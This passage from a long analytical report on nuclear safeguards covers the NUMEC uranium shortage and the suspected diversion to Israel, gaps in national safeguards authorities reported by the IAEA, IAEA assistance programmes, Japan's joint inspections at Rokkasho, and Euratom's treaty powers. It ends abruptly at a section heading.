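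The missing uranium may also have gone into waste, since plants of the period measured the uranium in their waste poorly. NUMEC buried some of its waste, and *Nuclear material doled out ‘like it was candy’ 50 years ago* (Thomas, 2017) suggests that excavating the old dump may be the only way to learn where the uranium is. Finding a large amount there would support process loss as the explanation, but finding none would not prove theft, because uranium also leaves a plant in gases and liquids.

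Charles Keller, who led the Oak Ridge office's oversight of Apollo's accounts, told the FBI in 1979 that NUMEC had probably lost most of the material through mishandling and sloppy operations. He thought that removing even 50 kg would have required a great deal of collusion. But he added that if he wanted to steal material himself, he would choose a plant with just such careless handling and bookkeeping.

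The NRC's own specialists disagreed with him about the difficulty of theft. In *A Safeguards Case Study of the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation*, a study for Congress, Altman, Hockert and Quinn (1980) concluded that a knowledgeable insider could have removed significant quantities of uranium in the mid-1960s without detection. They found nothing to indicate whether anyone had.

### The case for diversion to Israel

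NUMEC had a way to get uranium to Israel. Its joint venture with Israel developed machines for irradiating food, and it sent large packages of radioactive sources there that no government inspector checked. In 1968 an informant told the FBI that it would have been simple to hide large quantities of highly enriched uranium in the irradiators. Gilinsky and Mattson (2014) argue in *Did Israel steal bomb-grade uranium from the United States?* that Israel also had a motive, because it wanted bomb material before its reactor at Dimona was producing enough plutonium. Motive and opportunity narrow the list of suspects but do not show that any uranium left the plant.

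Shapiro's contacts are harder to dismiss. On 10 September 1968 four Israelis visited Apollo, officially to discuss small plutonium-powered generators. The letter asking the AEC to approve the visit described one of them, Rafael Eitan, as a chemist. He was a senior officer of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, and had led the team that captured the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann. Two of the others also came from Israeli intelligence, under false job titles. The deception suggests that the visitors had secret business. But they came three years after the AEC discovered the shortage, so the visit cannot explain how that uranium disappeared. It could at most be evidence of later losses or of an arrangement that already existed.

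In 1980 a former NUMEC employee told the FBI that one night in the spring of 1965 he had watched men load canisters of the type used for highly enriched uranium onto a truck. He said that he had read "Israel" on the shipping order before an armed guard sent him away, and that a manager had threatened to dismiss him if he talked. This is the most direct testimony of a diversion in the files, but he gave it fifteen years later, after losing his job at the plant, and he did not see what was in the canisters. The FBI does not appear to have followed it up.

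The evidence that seems to have convinced the CIA came from Israel. Several officials whom the agency briefed said that in 1968 it had samples from around Dimona containing traces of highly enriched uranium from the US enrichment plant at Portsmouth, Ohio. Seaborg recorded in 1978 that government inspectors had told him of such a find. His note also contains an innocent explanation, that the United States had officially sold enriched uranium to Israel.

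Whether that explanation works depends on the enrichment of the traces. According to Mattson, the official sales supplied 93 per cent enriched fuel to a research reactor about 100 km from Dimona. Portsmouth was the only source of uranium enriched to 97.7 per cent. All of it went into fuel for US naval reactors, and NUMEC processed some of it. Traces at 97.7 per cent would rule out the official sales as the source. They would not identify Apollo for certain, because other companies also made naval fuel. Nor can traces show whether the quantity was grams or a hundred kilograms. No CIA document released so far gives the enrichment.

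Officials who heard the CIA's case reached different conclusions. John Marcum of the National Security Council staff called it "persuasive, though not conclusive" in July 1977. Days later the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, told President Carter that for every piece of evidence there was another supporting the opposite conclusion, and that one had to judge by instinct. GAO found in 1978 that professional opinion differed even within the CIA. The NRC wrote to a senator in 2009 that it had no specific evidence of diversion but could not unequivocally rule it out.

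The strongest advocates of the diversion theory do not quite agree on how conclusive the evidence is. Gilinsky considers Israel's responsibility established beyond a reasonable doubt, while Mattson describes the evidence as "strong but not incontrovertible". Mattson's wording seems better, because the case depends heavily on a laboratory result that no outsider has seen. The CIA has released none of the operational records behind its summaries and has not named the laboratory. Helms's 1968 letter became public in 2014, but with twelve lines blacked out just before his request for an investigation.

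### What changed after Apollo

Keller told the FBI that the uranium which should have been in the plant was not there, but that "there is absolutely no way to say how or where it went". A theft, a badly measured waste drum and a blocked pipe can all produce the same shortage in the accounts. Investigators can distinguish them only with other evidence from the time of the loss, such as a record of who entered the store or what a departing truck contained. The AEC's rules had not required such records at Apollo, and the 1965 survey team could not create them afterwards.

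Later US practice is meant to supply this evidence. According to GAO, by the mid-1970s the Energy Research and Development Administration, which had inherited the AEC's research and weapons work, was running one basic system of accounting and material control to detect thefts and another of physical security. The DOE history describes how they work together. Each plant has statistical control limits for its inventory difference, the American term for MUF since 1978. If a difference falls outside those limits or an item is missing, staff must analyse and explain it as far as they can, and the plant may have to stop work until they have resolved it. They also check for security breaches, because a difference is considered less likely to be malicious if there is no sign of a breach. In the 1960s a lack of reported breaches at Apollo would have given little reassurance, since the AEC did not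 require private plants to have the protection that would reveal them.

The government also began to publish its shortages in August 1977, when the NRC and the energy department released their first separate reports on inventory differences. GAO's *Reconciliation of Special Nuclear Material Unaccounted For* (1978) notes that the figures did not match those that Congress and GAO had formally received. Despite the new measures, GAO found in 1980 that safeguards at federal reprocessing plants could not assure timely detection of a diversion, and that someone could take enough material for a weapon without being noticed.

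The Nuclear Materials Management and Safeguards System is now the central US ledger for nuclear material. NRC's *International Safeguards*, a page archived in 2012, describes it as the national system through which the United States applies domestic safeguards. Officials can use it to compare one plant's shipments with another's receipts, so a company is no longer the only source for what it sent away. It cannot show what happens to uranium inside a single plant, where the Apollo shortage arose.

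The NRC now regulates commercial plants. Because it does not promote the industry it inspects, it does not have the conflict of interest that the AEC had at Apollo. DOE, however, oversees sites that it also owns, including those that make weapons. In 2012 the only US facility under IAEA inspection, a storage vault at Savannah River, belonged to DOE and was therefore outside the NRC's authority.

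## How capable and independent national authorities are

The US Atomic Energy Commission could not explain the loss at Apollo even with its money, laboratories and legal powers. Many of the national authorities that now report to the IAEA have a much smaller task but far fewer resources. In its *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019), the IAEA told its Board of Governors that some authorities lacked the legal power, independence from operators, resources or technical skill to carry out their safeguards agreements. Each weakness harms the accounts sent to the IAEA in a different way.

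### What each weakness does to the data

An authority without enough legal power sends incomplete accounts. A reactor operator has a reason to cooperate because it needs a licence, but a university with some old uranium in storage may never have heard of safeguards. If no law obliges the university to report, the authority can only ask it to. Any material the university leaves out will not show up as material unaccounted for (MUF), because it never entered the books. In its report for 2019, the IAEA (2020) found that nuclear law did not sufficiently cover safeguards in about a quarter of states, ten of which had at least one plant under safeguards. A weak law also hampers inspections, since an authority that cannot order an operator to let inspectors in cannot promise the IAEA access.

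Where the authority depends on the operator, the accounts may be complete and on time, but nobody outside the plant has questioned them. The reports for 2018 and 2019 mention this weakness but do not give the number of states that have it. The nearest figure is for 2019, when authorities in 20 states with at least one plant had only limited ability to validate operators' information independently before sending it on. About half of all states under safeguards had a small quantities protocol, which is for countries without nuclear plants, so these 20 were probably at least a fifth of the states with plants. The figure does not separate authorities that were too close to the operator from those that lacked staff or instruments.

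A shortage of staff and money mostly makes the data late. An inventory list that is 40 days late arrives 70 days after the stocktaking, and a state could have turned plutonium oxide into weapon components well before then. The delay matters less if inspectors attended the stocktaking and saw the operator's list that day, and more if the material is being moved. In 2018 some states failed to give advance notice of receipts and transfers, which can cause inspectors to miss the chance to measure or seal a shipment before it leaves.

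Poor technical skill produces wrong figures. Suppose the fuel plant in the earlier example weighs its shipments on a scale that reads 0.3 per cent low. It ships 1,190 kg of plutonium in a balance period but records about 3.6 kg less, and the difference appears as MUF. After three such periods the books show a cumulative loss of nearly 11 kg, more than a significant quantity, although no plutonium is missing. A scale that read high by the same amount would be worse, because it could hide a real loss of that size. A competent authority would notice that the plant's errors are always in the same direction and have the scale recalibrated.

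The IAEA reported that operators' measurements of bulk material generally met international standards in 2019, but it found bias, poor measurement or poor accounting practice in 21 material balance areas. That is about one in four, if the agency evaluated a similar number of areas to the 83 it evaluated in 2018. It found no indication of diversion at any of the 21.

### The IAEA's figures for 2018 and 2019

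In 2018, according to the IAEA, a quarter of states had no established safeguards authority or no contact who responded. In another quarter, the authority did not respond satisfactorily to the agency's requests. Safeguards applied in 182 states that year, so each quarter is about 45 states.

Many of these countries probably have very little nuclear material. The report for 2019 gives a narrower figure of about 24 countries with no responsive contact, a quarter of the states with a working small quantities protocol. The two figures measure different things, so the lower one doesn't show progress. The IAEA saw "only modest improvements" in both years.

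Its figures on reporting support this. In the table, "very late" means that more than a fifth of a state's reports or declarations were over 40 days late, the threshold the IAEA used for 2018.

| States with reporting problems | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory lists or balance reports missing | 14 | 12 | fewer |
| Accounting reports very late | 15 | 18 | slightly fewer |
| No Additional Protocol declarations sent | 24 | 24 | 23 |
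| of these, never sent a first declaration | 18 | 17 | 16 |
| Additional Protocol declarations very late | 20 | 22 | 18 |

In every year from 2013 to 2019, more than 30 per cent of the states with an Additional Protocol had trouble with their declarations. In 2019, 23 states sent no declarations, and 21 of them had a small quantities protocol. The 18 states that sent theirs late are more worrying, since five of them had at least one plant under safeguards. Ten of the 18 had also been late before.

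The IAEA has difficulty getting its inspectors into some countries. A government has to accept each inspector's designation and may also require a visa. In both 2018 and 2019, about a tenth of states caused visa problems. About a fifth restricted designations, for instance by accepting only a few inspectors, which left the agency with fewer people to send when plans changed.

However, these access figures are a poor measure of national authorities. Nuclear regulators do not usually issue visas, and a government with an excellent authority may still prefer to admit few inspectors. In 2019 three states kept inspectors out of parts of declared plants where, according to the national authorities, there was no nuclear material. The IAEA wanted to check this itself. It had resolved one of the three cases by the end of the year, and better training for the national authorities would not necessarily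 have secured access in the other two.

Despite all these problems, the IAEA found nothing in 2019 that it judged to be a proliferation concern. This is somewhat reassuring, but missing reports also give its analysts less information in which to spot a warning sign. The agency has since become stricter about states with old small quantities protocols, which suspend both the state's duty to send an initial report on its material and the IAEA's right to verify it. For 2018, the IAEA still drew conclusions for the 35 states that had these protocols. By mid-2025, when 13 states still had them, it no longer drew any conclusions for those states.

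### What has become public since

The figures for 2018 and 2019 come from full implementation reports, which the IAEA restricts to official use but which appeared on the website Arms Control Law. The Board normally releases only the opening statement and a background summary, and the summary for 2018 described weak authorities but did not give their number. In *Agenda item 5(c)* (Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, 2026), a statement to the Board in June 2026, Australia asked the Board to release the same two parts of the report for 2025. No comparable figures on national authorities for 2023 to 2025 appear to be public, so it is hard to know how many states still have nobody to answer the IAEA's letters.

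Some indirect measures have improved. The number of Non-Proliferation Treaty members without a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force fell from eleven at the end of 2018 to three in June 2025. By then 127 states were using the State Declarations Portal, a secure website that the IAEA launched in 2017 for reports and correspondence. The portal should reduce delays, and it keeps a record of past exchanges for officials who take over the job. But an authority can still use it to submit an operator's figures without checking them.

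### A mission by invitation

A state that wants its system examined can request a mission from the IAEA Safeguards and SSAC Advisory Service (ISSAS), which began in 2004. Under the IAEA's guidelines (2021), any state with a safeguards agreement may apply, even one with no significant nuclear activities. The request must come from an appropriate level of government, and the head of the IAEA's safeguards department must approve it. Preparation takes six to nine months, during which the state and the agency agree on the scope and the state compiles material about its system for the team to read in advance.

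A team of IAEA staff and outside experts then carries out the review, usually in three to seven working days. At the national level, it looks at the law, accounting and reporting, import and export controls, information systems, national inspections, and the authority's staffing and training. It can also examine how plants and smaller users of nuclear material keep their accounts and receive inspectors. These topics cover all four weaknesses, but the mission "is not a safeguards inspection", according to the guidelines, and a few days leave little time to test whether the accounts are right.

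The team gives the state a report that contains recommendations and suggestions and notes good practices, which the state can use to draw up a plan of action. Outsiders learn much less, as the IAEA's progress brief on its assistance programme names the countries that recent missions visited but does not list what the teams found.

The service is also small. It carried out 24 missions in 23 countries between 2004 and October 2021. At that pace, it would need more than a century to reach every state with a safeguards agreement.

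The IAEA can also assess a national authority without an invitation. When it evaluates a state, it uses an internal data-collection tool called the State questionnaire, which helps it judge how the authority and accounting system perform and where they need help. The IAEA reported in 2025 that it had replaced an outdated version. In principle, the IAEA can use the questionnaire to identify a weak authority that would never ask for a mission, but it does not learn from it what an outside team learns by talking to the authority's staff and visiting its plants.

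### From Ghana's mission to its nuclear law

Since 2020 the IAEA has offered longer-term help than a mission provides through its Comprehensive Capacity-Building Initiative for SSACs and SRAs (COMPASS). SRA is the agency's abbreviation for a safeguards authority. The pilot phase ran until March 2023 in Guatemala, Jordan, Malaysia, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and Uzbekistan. A second round began in January 2024 with Bangladesh, Bolivia, Cameroon and Ghana.

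An ISSAS team had completed its mission to Ghana by July 2024. The IAEA and Ghanaian officials then turned the recommendations into a workplan with a timetable and performance indicators, and the IAEA began looking for partner countries with suitable experience, up to three for each participant. Before the end of the year, Ghanaian officials took part in two online consultations on writing procedures, and IAEA lawyers held a briefing to prepare a review of the country's nuclear law and regulations.

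A joint review of Ghana's nuclear safeguards regulations took place in Vienna over four days in February 2025. The Embassy of Ghana in Vienna's *COMPASS Joint Review of Nuclear Safeguards Related Regulations of Ghana* (2025) lists the Nuclear Regulatory Authority and the Attorney General's Department among the participants. The government's lawyers needed to attend because a regulator can rewrite its own procedures but cannot give itself new powers. The review will strengthen the authority only if Ghana then amends its law or regulations.

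Bangladesh received more practical help. It had hosted its ISSAS mission in 2022, so the IAEA already knew what the country needed. Besides reviewing regulations, the agency trained the Bangladeshi regulator's staff in nuclear material accounting and held a mock inspection at the Rooppur nuclear power plant.

The IAEA counted 16 COMPASS activities in 2024, but half of them were launch events and bilateral meetings. The programme depends mainly on voluntary contributions outside the regular budget. Eighteen states and the European Commission act as partners, and nine states have given money to the current round. The nine include Saudi Arabia, which received help in the pilot phase.

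Some evidence suggests that this help works, but it comes from the people involved. According to the IAEA, the pilot phase led to new laws, regulations or procedures in the participating states and improved their technical capabilities. In the IAEA's annual report for 2023, Nurul Hafiza binti Mohamed Aliasrudin, an official at Malaysia's Department of Atomic Energy, credits COMPASS with helping her country find gaps, review its regulations and develop licence conditions. A better test would be whether these states' reports have since become more punctual and their measurements more accurate. The agency's progress brief gives no figures on either, but the IAEA plans a long-term evaluation.

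### States that do not ask

Both ISSAS and COMPASS depend on states volunteering to take part. A government that does not answer the IAEA's letters is unlikely to invite a team to examine the reasons, and one that knows its authority is too close to the operator may not want outsiders to document this.

The choice of COMPASS countries gives some support to this worry. Five of the eleven (Bangladesh, Ghana, Jordan, Türkiye and Uzbekistan) already had the IAEA's broader conclusion for 2018, a slightly higher share than among all states with comprehensive agreements (70 out of 174). The programme has therefore not concentrated on the states about which the IAEA knew least. However, the broader conclusion is an imperfect guide to need. Bangladesh had it, but a country with its first large nuclear plant needs a stronger authority than before, and training officials early is easier than correcting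 years of bad accounts.

The IAEA presents the voluntary setting as an advantage, because it allows frank discussion between national officials and experts. This is plausible, since officials who feared an inspection would have reason to hide weaknesses. The agency also points out that the quality of a national system can affect how much verification the IAEA needs to do, which gives governments a reason to improve their systems. If a state does not ask for help, the IAEA still raises problems with the national authority and does extra work itself. In 2019 it had to make an additional effort to resolve questions with 21 states.

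This reply is convincing for governments that want a good authority but cannot afford one. It is weaker for those that do not care, because the IAEA bears much of the burden of a bad authority. But choosing the neediest states does not solve the problem either. In 2019 the agency selected 19 states that had never sent an initial inventory report or a first Additional Protocol declaration, identified the main causes and drew up a plan to help each authority. By the time it reported to the Board, one state had sent its declaration and another its inventory report. For 2020 the IAEA planned to work with states that had at least one plant and had expressed an interest in taking part.

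## Japan's national inspectorate and its joint inspections with the IAEA

If the IAEA can rely heavily on any state's inspectors, Japan's are obvious candidates. Japan has few of the weaknesses that the IAEA has found in other national systems. It has its own inspectors and analytical laboratories, and it first received the IAEA's broader conclusion for 2003. It also has a lot of nuclear material to inspect. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Safeguards Activities in Japan in 2025* reports 213 tonnes of plutonium in the country at the end of that year, about four-fifths of it at power reactors.

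### Who keeps the accounts

Japan set up the Nuclear Regulation Authority in 2012, after the Fukushima accident, as a regulator independent of the promotion of nuclear energy. The authority took over safeguards in April 2013 from the education and science ministry, which also supported nuclear research. Its Japan Safeguards Office directs the work, but the Nuclear Material Control Center (NMCC), a private foundation that gets most of its budget from the government, carries out nearly all routine inspections. NMCC has processed the national accounts since 1977 and has done inspections since January 2000. NMCC's *Human and Financial Resources* lists 160 staff, including 30 qualified inspectors and 40 chemical analysts, and an annual budget of $30 million.

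The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Comprehensive Summary of Safeguards in Japan* (2019) describes how accounting reports reach the IAEA. Operators send them to the authority, which forwards them to NMCC. NMCC compares each report with the plant's earlier ones and with those of other plants, asks the operator to correct mistakes, and converts the data into the IAEA's format. The authority then submits the reports to the IAEA through the foreign ministry. The authority received 4,958 reports in 2025, but three-quarters came from users of tiny quantities that are exempt from safeguards, such as laboratories that stain samples with uranium.

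The Nuclear Material Control Center (NMCC) is mostly separate from the operators. Its brochure from about 2008 mentions research it did at the request of the Japan Atomic Energy Agency and the electricity companies, whose plants are under safeguards. This is a much weaker tie than a plant manager running the national accounts, but it gives NMCC a reason to stay on good terms with the operators.

### The price of equality with Euratom

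Japan's national inspections were part of a bargain. The Japan Times (2012) reports, citing declassified papers, that in 1969 Japanese diplomats wanted equality with the United States, which would not have to accept inspections. The United States resisted, and Japan asked instead for the same treatment as Euratom. When Japan signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970, it declared that its safeguards agreement must not put it at a substantial disadvantage, especially compared with Euratom's members.

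*On Japan's Ratification of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (1975), an internal paper of Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, explains that inspection arrangements mattered because Japan expected to depend increasingly on nuclear power and wanted to keep its industrial secrets. In November 1973 the IAEA agreed in principle to inspect Japan by the same method and with the same workload as Euratom, provided Japan developed a comparable national inspection system.

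Japan accepted this condition in its comprehensive safeguards agreement, which the IAEA published as *The Text of the Agreement of 4 March 1977* (1978). Article 3 includes "independent verification" among the tasks of the national system. The model agreement does not require this, so Japan took on roughly what the IAEA called level II.

In return, the protocol attached to the IAEA's *Agreement Between the Government of Japan and the International Atomic Energy Agency* requires the IAEA to treat Japan no less favourably than any other state or group of states, as long as Japan's system achieves and maintains equivalent functional independence and technical effectiveness. The protocol gives no test of equivalence. It makes the inspection effort that the two sides agree for each plant the actual maximum under normal conditions, which include Japan carrying out its own inspections there and achieving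 its technical objective. If Japan neglected a plant, the IAEA could therefore send more of its own inspectors.

Under Article 13, the Japanese and IAEA inspectorates inspect at the same time, and IAEA inspectors observe the Japanese inspectors' work whenever this is enough for their purpose. They may do more if the Subsidiary Arrangements provide for it, or if an unforeseen need is "essential and urgent". Japan tells the IAEA in advance which items it will inspect, so that the IAEA can use statistical sampling to choose which inspections to attend. Japan then gives the IAEA its working papers from the inspections the IAEA attended and reports on the others.

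As written, the protocol comes close to letting Japan do the measuring, but there seems to be more duplication in practice than it envisaged. According to NMCC's brochure, state inspectors' work "essentially mirror[s]" that of their IAEA counterparts, and both take samples at plants that handle bulk material.

### Following a sample through Rokkasho

The Rokkasho reprocessing plant in northern Japan is the hardest test of joint inspection. It can process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, containing about 8 tonnes of plutonium. The plant in the earlier example, whose annual balance had a standard error of 80 kg, handled the same amount of plutonium. Ehinger and Johnson (2009), in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, write that planners always recognised that measurements alone could not reliably detect the loss of a significant quantity at Rokkasho. Japan still classes the plant as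 under construction, but the operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, has already put plutonium through it in tests.

Japan schedules inspections in cooperation with the IAEA, and staff of both inspectorates meet daily at the plant. The IAEA prepares the plan for sampling tanks of solution to determine how much plutonium they contain, so the Japanese inspectors do not decide which tanks the IAEA checks.

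The operator's automatic machinery sends an empty vial through an aluminium pipe at 20 metres per second to one of 23 sampling benches, where a needle draws solution from the chosen tank into the vial. The vial then travels to the inspectors' laboratory. Because the operator owns the machinery, the IAEA needs to be sure that the solution came from the right tank and that nobody swapped the vial on the way. The inspectorates have therefore installed their own detectors along the pipes to track each vial and record its flight time. But the machinery can sample only a few tanks at once and must be scheduled well in advance, which makes surprise sampling difficult.

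Inspectors calculate the amount of plutonium in a tank by multiplying the concentration in the sample by the volume of solution. For the 12 most important vessels they have separate pressure instruments, which measured volume to within 0.05 per cent during commissioning. For another 80 vessels they mostly split the signal from the operator's sensors and send a copy to the inspectors' computer.

The IAEA and NMCC have shared the on-site laboratory since the mid-2000s. They analyse samples jointly or separately, and each evaluates the results independently. This gives them results quickly, and they don't have to ship most samples to the IAEA's laboratory near Vienna. However, errors in a shared instrument, or tampering with it, could affect both parties' results. Ehinger and Johnson therefore want procedures that protect the samples, instruments and software so that each party can reach an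 independent result.

The IAEA also has no easy substitute for the laboratory. *Back-up plan for On-Site Laboratory at Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* explains that the plant produces too many samples to ship elsewhere. If the laboratory were unavailable, the inspectorates would have to use the operator's laboratory, which was not designed for safeguards, and would need a way to authenticate both the samples and the analysis.

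### Shared seals, cameras and detectors

The two inspectorates also share most of the equipment that monitors the material between measurements. In the store for finished plutonium powder, two cameras overlook the pits, neutron detectors register canisters as they pass, and a metal seal secures the back door. Ehinger and Johnson list 19 safeguards systems at Rokkasho and describe only one, a portable kit for checking uranium bottles, as not shared. The operator also uses some of the others.

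To authenticate shared equipment, the IAEA must confirm that the data come from the right instrument and that nobody has altered, removed or replaced them. Its methods include housings that reveal tampering, encryption, and samples taken at short notice. It can also compare readings from neighbouring tanks, because someone who falsified one reading would have to falsify the other to match. Neither the operator nor the state should normally see the IAEA's measurements before the operator has declared its own, so that the operator cannot adjust its declaration to match.

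A forum made up of five countries, the IAEA and the European Commission recommended using the operator's instruments where money and space were short. This saved less than the forum had hoped, because most of the equipment had few or no authentication features and adding them later was expensive. The inspectorates abandoned plans to share one system for measuring waste drums because they could not justify the cost of authenticating it. Ehinger and Johnson conclude that the operator, the state and the IAEA should each have independent systems wherever possible, although they will always have to share some in a crowded plant.

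The two inspectorates use the results for different purposes. NMCC reports to the Japan Safeguards Office, and the Nuclear Regulation Authority judges whether Japan's licensees have kept proper control of their material. It found that they had in 2025. The IAEA receives these results as part of the state's findings, but it must decide whether Japan itself has diverted any nuclear material.

### Inspection days before and after 2004

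In September 2004 Japan became the first country with a large nuclear industry to come under integrated safeguards. The IAEA uses this approach in states where it has drawn the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material remains in peaceful activities. In Japan, the approach replaced some scheduled inspections with random ones at short notice. The IAEA applied it first to ordinary power reactors, research reactors and spent fuel stores, then extended it to Rokkasho in 2008 and to the whole country by 2011.

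Japan's education and science ministry (MEXT) reported the national inspectors' effort for 2002 in *最近の我が国における保障措置の実施状況* (2003). ATOMICA, a Japanese online encyclopaedia of nuclear energy, covers 2003 and 2004, and the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Safeguards Activities in Japan in 2024* covers 2023 and 2024.

| Year | Person-days of national inspection | Of these, by NMCC |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 2,311 | 1,461 |
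| 2003 | 2,247 | not given |
| 2004 | 2,460 | not given |
| 2018 | 1,729 | 1,711 |
| 2019 | 1,638 | 1,620 |
| 2023 | 2,046 | 1,925 |
| 2024 | 1,912 | 1,798 |
| 2025 | 1,954 | 1,810 |

Japan's national inspectorate spent 27 per cent fewer days on inspections in 2019 than in 2003, but by 2025 the gap had shrunk to 13 per cent. These figures are a rough guide to the IAEA's own inspection days because the two inspectorates normally work at the same time. Not all of the drop can be attributed to integrated safeguards, since most Japanese reactors shut down after the 2011 earthquake, while preparations at Rokkasho added work.

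National inspectors spent far more time at reprocessing facilities than at power reactors. In 2025 they spent 717 person-days at three reprocessing facilities, none of which was in commercial operation, and 183 at 55 power reactor facilities. That is an average of 239 person-days per reprocessing facility and a little over three per reactor facility. The Nuclear Regulation Authority reports that integrated safeguards reduced the IAEA's effort especially at reactors and at plants that make low-enriched fuel, where accounting was already easiest.

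### Three discrepancies

The first well-known discrepancy arose at a plant in Tokai, north-east of Tokyo, that made reactor fuel from plutonium. Powder had settled inside its glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers or machines handle plutonium. In May 1994 the Nuclear Control Institute, a research and advocacy group in Washington, drew public attention to this hold-up of about 70 kg. The operator and the IAEA already knew about it and maintained that the plutonium was in the equipment and under safeguards. They were largely right, as the operator recovered most of the material, reducing the hold-up to less than 10 kg by late 1996.

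Until then, the inspectors had to estimate the hold-up from outside the glove boxes. An error of 10 per cent would have been 7 kg, almost a significant quantity. A national inspectorate using the same method would have had the same difficulty. Rokkasho has 142 neutron detectors on its glove boxes, partly to measure hold-up.

The second case concerned the reprocessing plant at Tokai. In January 2003 the Japanese government announced that since 1977 the plant had recovered 206 kg less plutonium than expected, out of roughly 6,900 kg. The shortfall was about 3 per cent, or about one significant quantity a year. In April the government lowered the unexplained amount to 59 kg, after attributing the rest to radioactive decay and to plutonium in waste and in the fuel's discarded metal casings. The remaining amount is just under 1 per cent of the total, about the measurement error the IAEA expects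 at such plants. An innocent explanation is therefore plausible, although 59 kg is more than seven significant quantities.

Ehinger and Johnson report that poor reactor calculations and poor control of material at the start of the process both contributed to the shipper/receiver differences at Tokai. Nobody can weigh the plutonium in spent fuel before dissolving it, so the reactor operator calculates how much the fuel contains. Past data showed errors specific to each type of reactor. The IAEA had recognised weaknesses at Tokai long before 2003. In 1987 it began a 28-item improvement plan, through which it learned that it did not understand the plant's operations well enough and had had little or no say in the plant's design.

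The third discrepancy was an omission rather than a measurement problem. In June 2014 Kyodo News reported that Japan had left 640 kg of plutonium out of its published stock figures for two years, which the Japanese website Kakujoho had noticed. The plutonium was in fresh fuel that a power company had loaded into the Genkai 3 reactor in March 2011. The reactor did not restart after the Fukushima accident, and the company later took the fuel out unused. Japan's Atomic Energy Commission said it had left out the fuel because it considered fuel inside a reactor to be already in use. The figures were part of a voluntary declaration, separate from the accounting reports that safeguards require, and the government maintained that those reports had included the fuel.

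None of these cases showed a diversion. In two of them, outsiders told the public what the authorities had known or overlooked, which is an argument for publishing the accounts in detail. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's yearly summary includes stocks and inspection days but not the material unaccounted for (MUF). *Data*, a web page by the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC), a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, gives MUF figures for 2004 that the group had to obtain itself.

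### What the national inspectors add

The general objection to relying on a state's own data also applies to NMCC, because its inspectors follow the Japanese government's instructions. Shared equipment could help a government that diverted plutonium together with the operator, since the state would know where the detectors are and what they record. Ehinger and Johnson therefore ask for assurance that the state cannot use such knowledge "in collaboration with the operator" to defeat the IAEA's safeguards.

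Defenders reply that national inspectors improve the data and free the IAEA's staff for other work. There is good support for the claim that they improve the data. NMCC catches errors in reports before they reach the IAEA, and the IAEA, NMCC and operators compare their measurements to find out whose are inaccurate. Sato, Toervenyi and colleagues describe how specialists from the IAEA, NMCC and the Japanese authorities reviewed the chemical analyses done by Rokkasho's operator and recommended improvements.

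The claim about effort is harder to assess. Japan provides money, laboratory staff and equipment that the IAEA would otherwise have to find, but authentication offsets some of the savings. The IAEA could introduce integrated safeguards only after drawing the broader conclusion for Japan. National inspectors may have helped it resolve questions, but it could not draw that conclusion from their findings alone.

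The IAEA has nevertheless chosen to share equipment again at J-MOX, a fuel plant under construction next to the Rokkasho reprocessing plant. In *J-MOX Project*, Chew, Emmer and colleagues describe plans for more than 20 automatic measuring systems and more than 50 cameras, with ownership divided among the operator, the Japan Safeguards Office and the IAEA. This time the IAEA takes part in every step from design to maintenance, including deciding how to split and authenticate the signals from the operator's glove-box detectors. Chew, Emmer and colleagues, who work for the three organisations, consider it impossible to safeguard such a plant without pooling resources.

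## Euratom's powers over operators and their use at Sellafield

The European Commission, the European Union's executive, runs safeguards for the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom). Euratom's inspectors are Commission officials, whereas Japan's national inspectors work for their own government. The Commission has direct legal authority over nuclear companies, so it can demand their records, send in inspectors and punish them without going through their governments. The IAEA's rights rest on agreements with states, so if an operator is uncooperative, the IAEA has to take the matter up with the government.

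### What Chapter VII allows

Six countries founded Euratom in 1957 to build up a nuclear industry, and fear of a West German bomb was one of their motives. Ozga (2001), in *The Principles of Nuclear Control*, adds that the founders wanted American reactors and uranium, so they had reason to make their controls look strict. An early plan would have made Euratom the sole owner of all fissile material and restricted that material to peaceful uses. France insisted on keeping the option of nuclear weapons, and West Germany resisted common ownership. The treaty still made Euratom the formal owner of plutonium and enriched uranium, but it exempted military programmes.

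Chapter VII of the Euratom Treaty (Articles 77 to 85) sets out the safeguards. Article 77 requires the Commission to satisfy itself that nobody diverts material from the use its holder has declared, and that Euratom meets its safeguards commitments to other countries and the IAEA. Because the Commission judges diversion against the operator's own declaration, a company that declares plutonium for reactor fuel and uses it for something else has in principle broken the rule, even if the new use is peaceful.

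Articles 78 and 79 require operators to describe their plants to the Commission and to keep records of their material. The Commission then issues "particular safeguard provisions" for each plant, which fix its balance areas, measuring points and stocktaking. These provisions resemble the IAEA's facility attachments, but Ozga points out that Euratom does not have to negotiate them. The Commission must consult the operator and the government closely, but it makes the final decision.

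Article 81 gives Euratom inspectors access to all places and data, and to everyone whose job involves the material. On routine inspections, the IAEA can visit only agreed strategic points. If a company refuses entry to Euratom inspectors, the Commission can ask the European Court of Justice to enforce the inspection.

The Commission has two ways to respond to a breach. Under Article 82 it can issue a directive ordering the member state to end the infringement, and take the state to the Court if it does not comply. Under Article 83 it can punish the company directly, with four sanctions of increasing severity:

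- a warning
- the withdrawal of benefits such as financial or technical assistance
- up to four months under the administration of a person or board that the Commission and the company's government choose together
- the withdrawal of some or all of the company's nuclear material

The sanctions do not include fines. An appeal to the Court suspends the sanctions unless the Court orders immediate enforcement. The Commission cannot take over a company's accounts entirely on its own authority, because the government has a say in choosing the administrators.

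Article 84 exempts material for defence needs once it is "in the course of being specially processed for this purpose" or in a military establishment. In a case about a military reactor in London, the European Court of Justice ruled that the treaty is civil in character and does not cover military installations at all. In March 2006 it dismissed a similar case about a British nuclear submarine. Both cases concerned radiation and waste rather than safeguards.

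Civil material in France is under Euratom safeguards, with special procedures for plants that may also serve defence. This commitment is much wider than France's voluntary offer to the IAEA. Euratom's safeguards can show whether French companies use civil material as they have declared, but they cannot stop France from making weapons.

### The regulation of 2025

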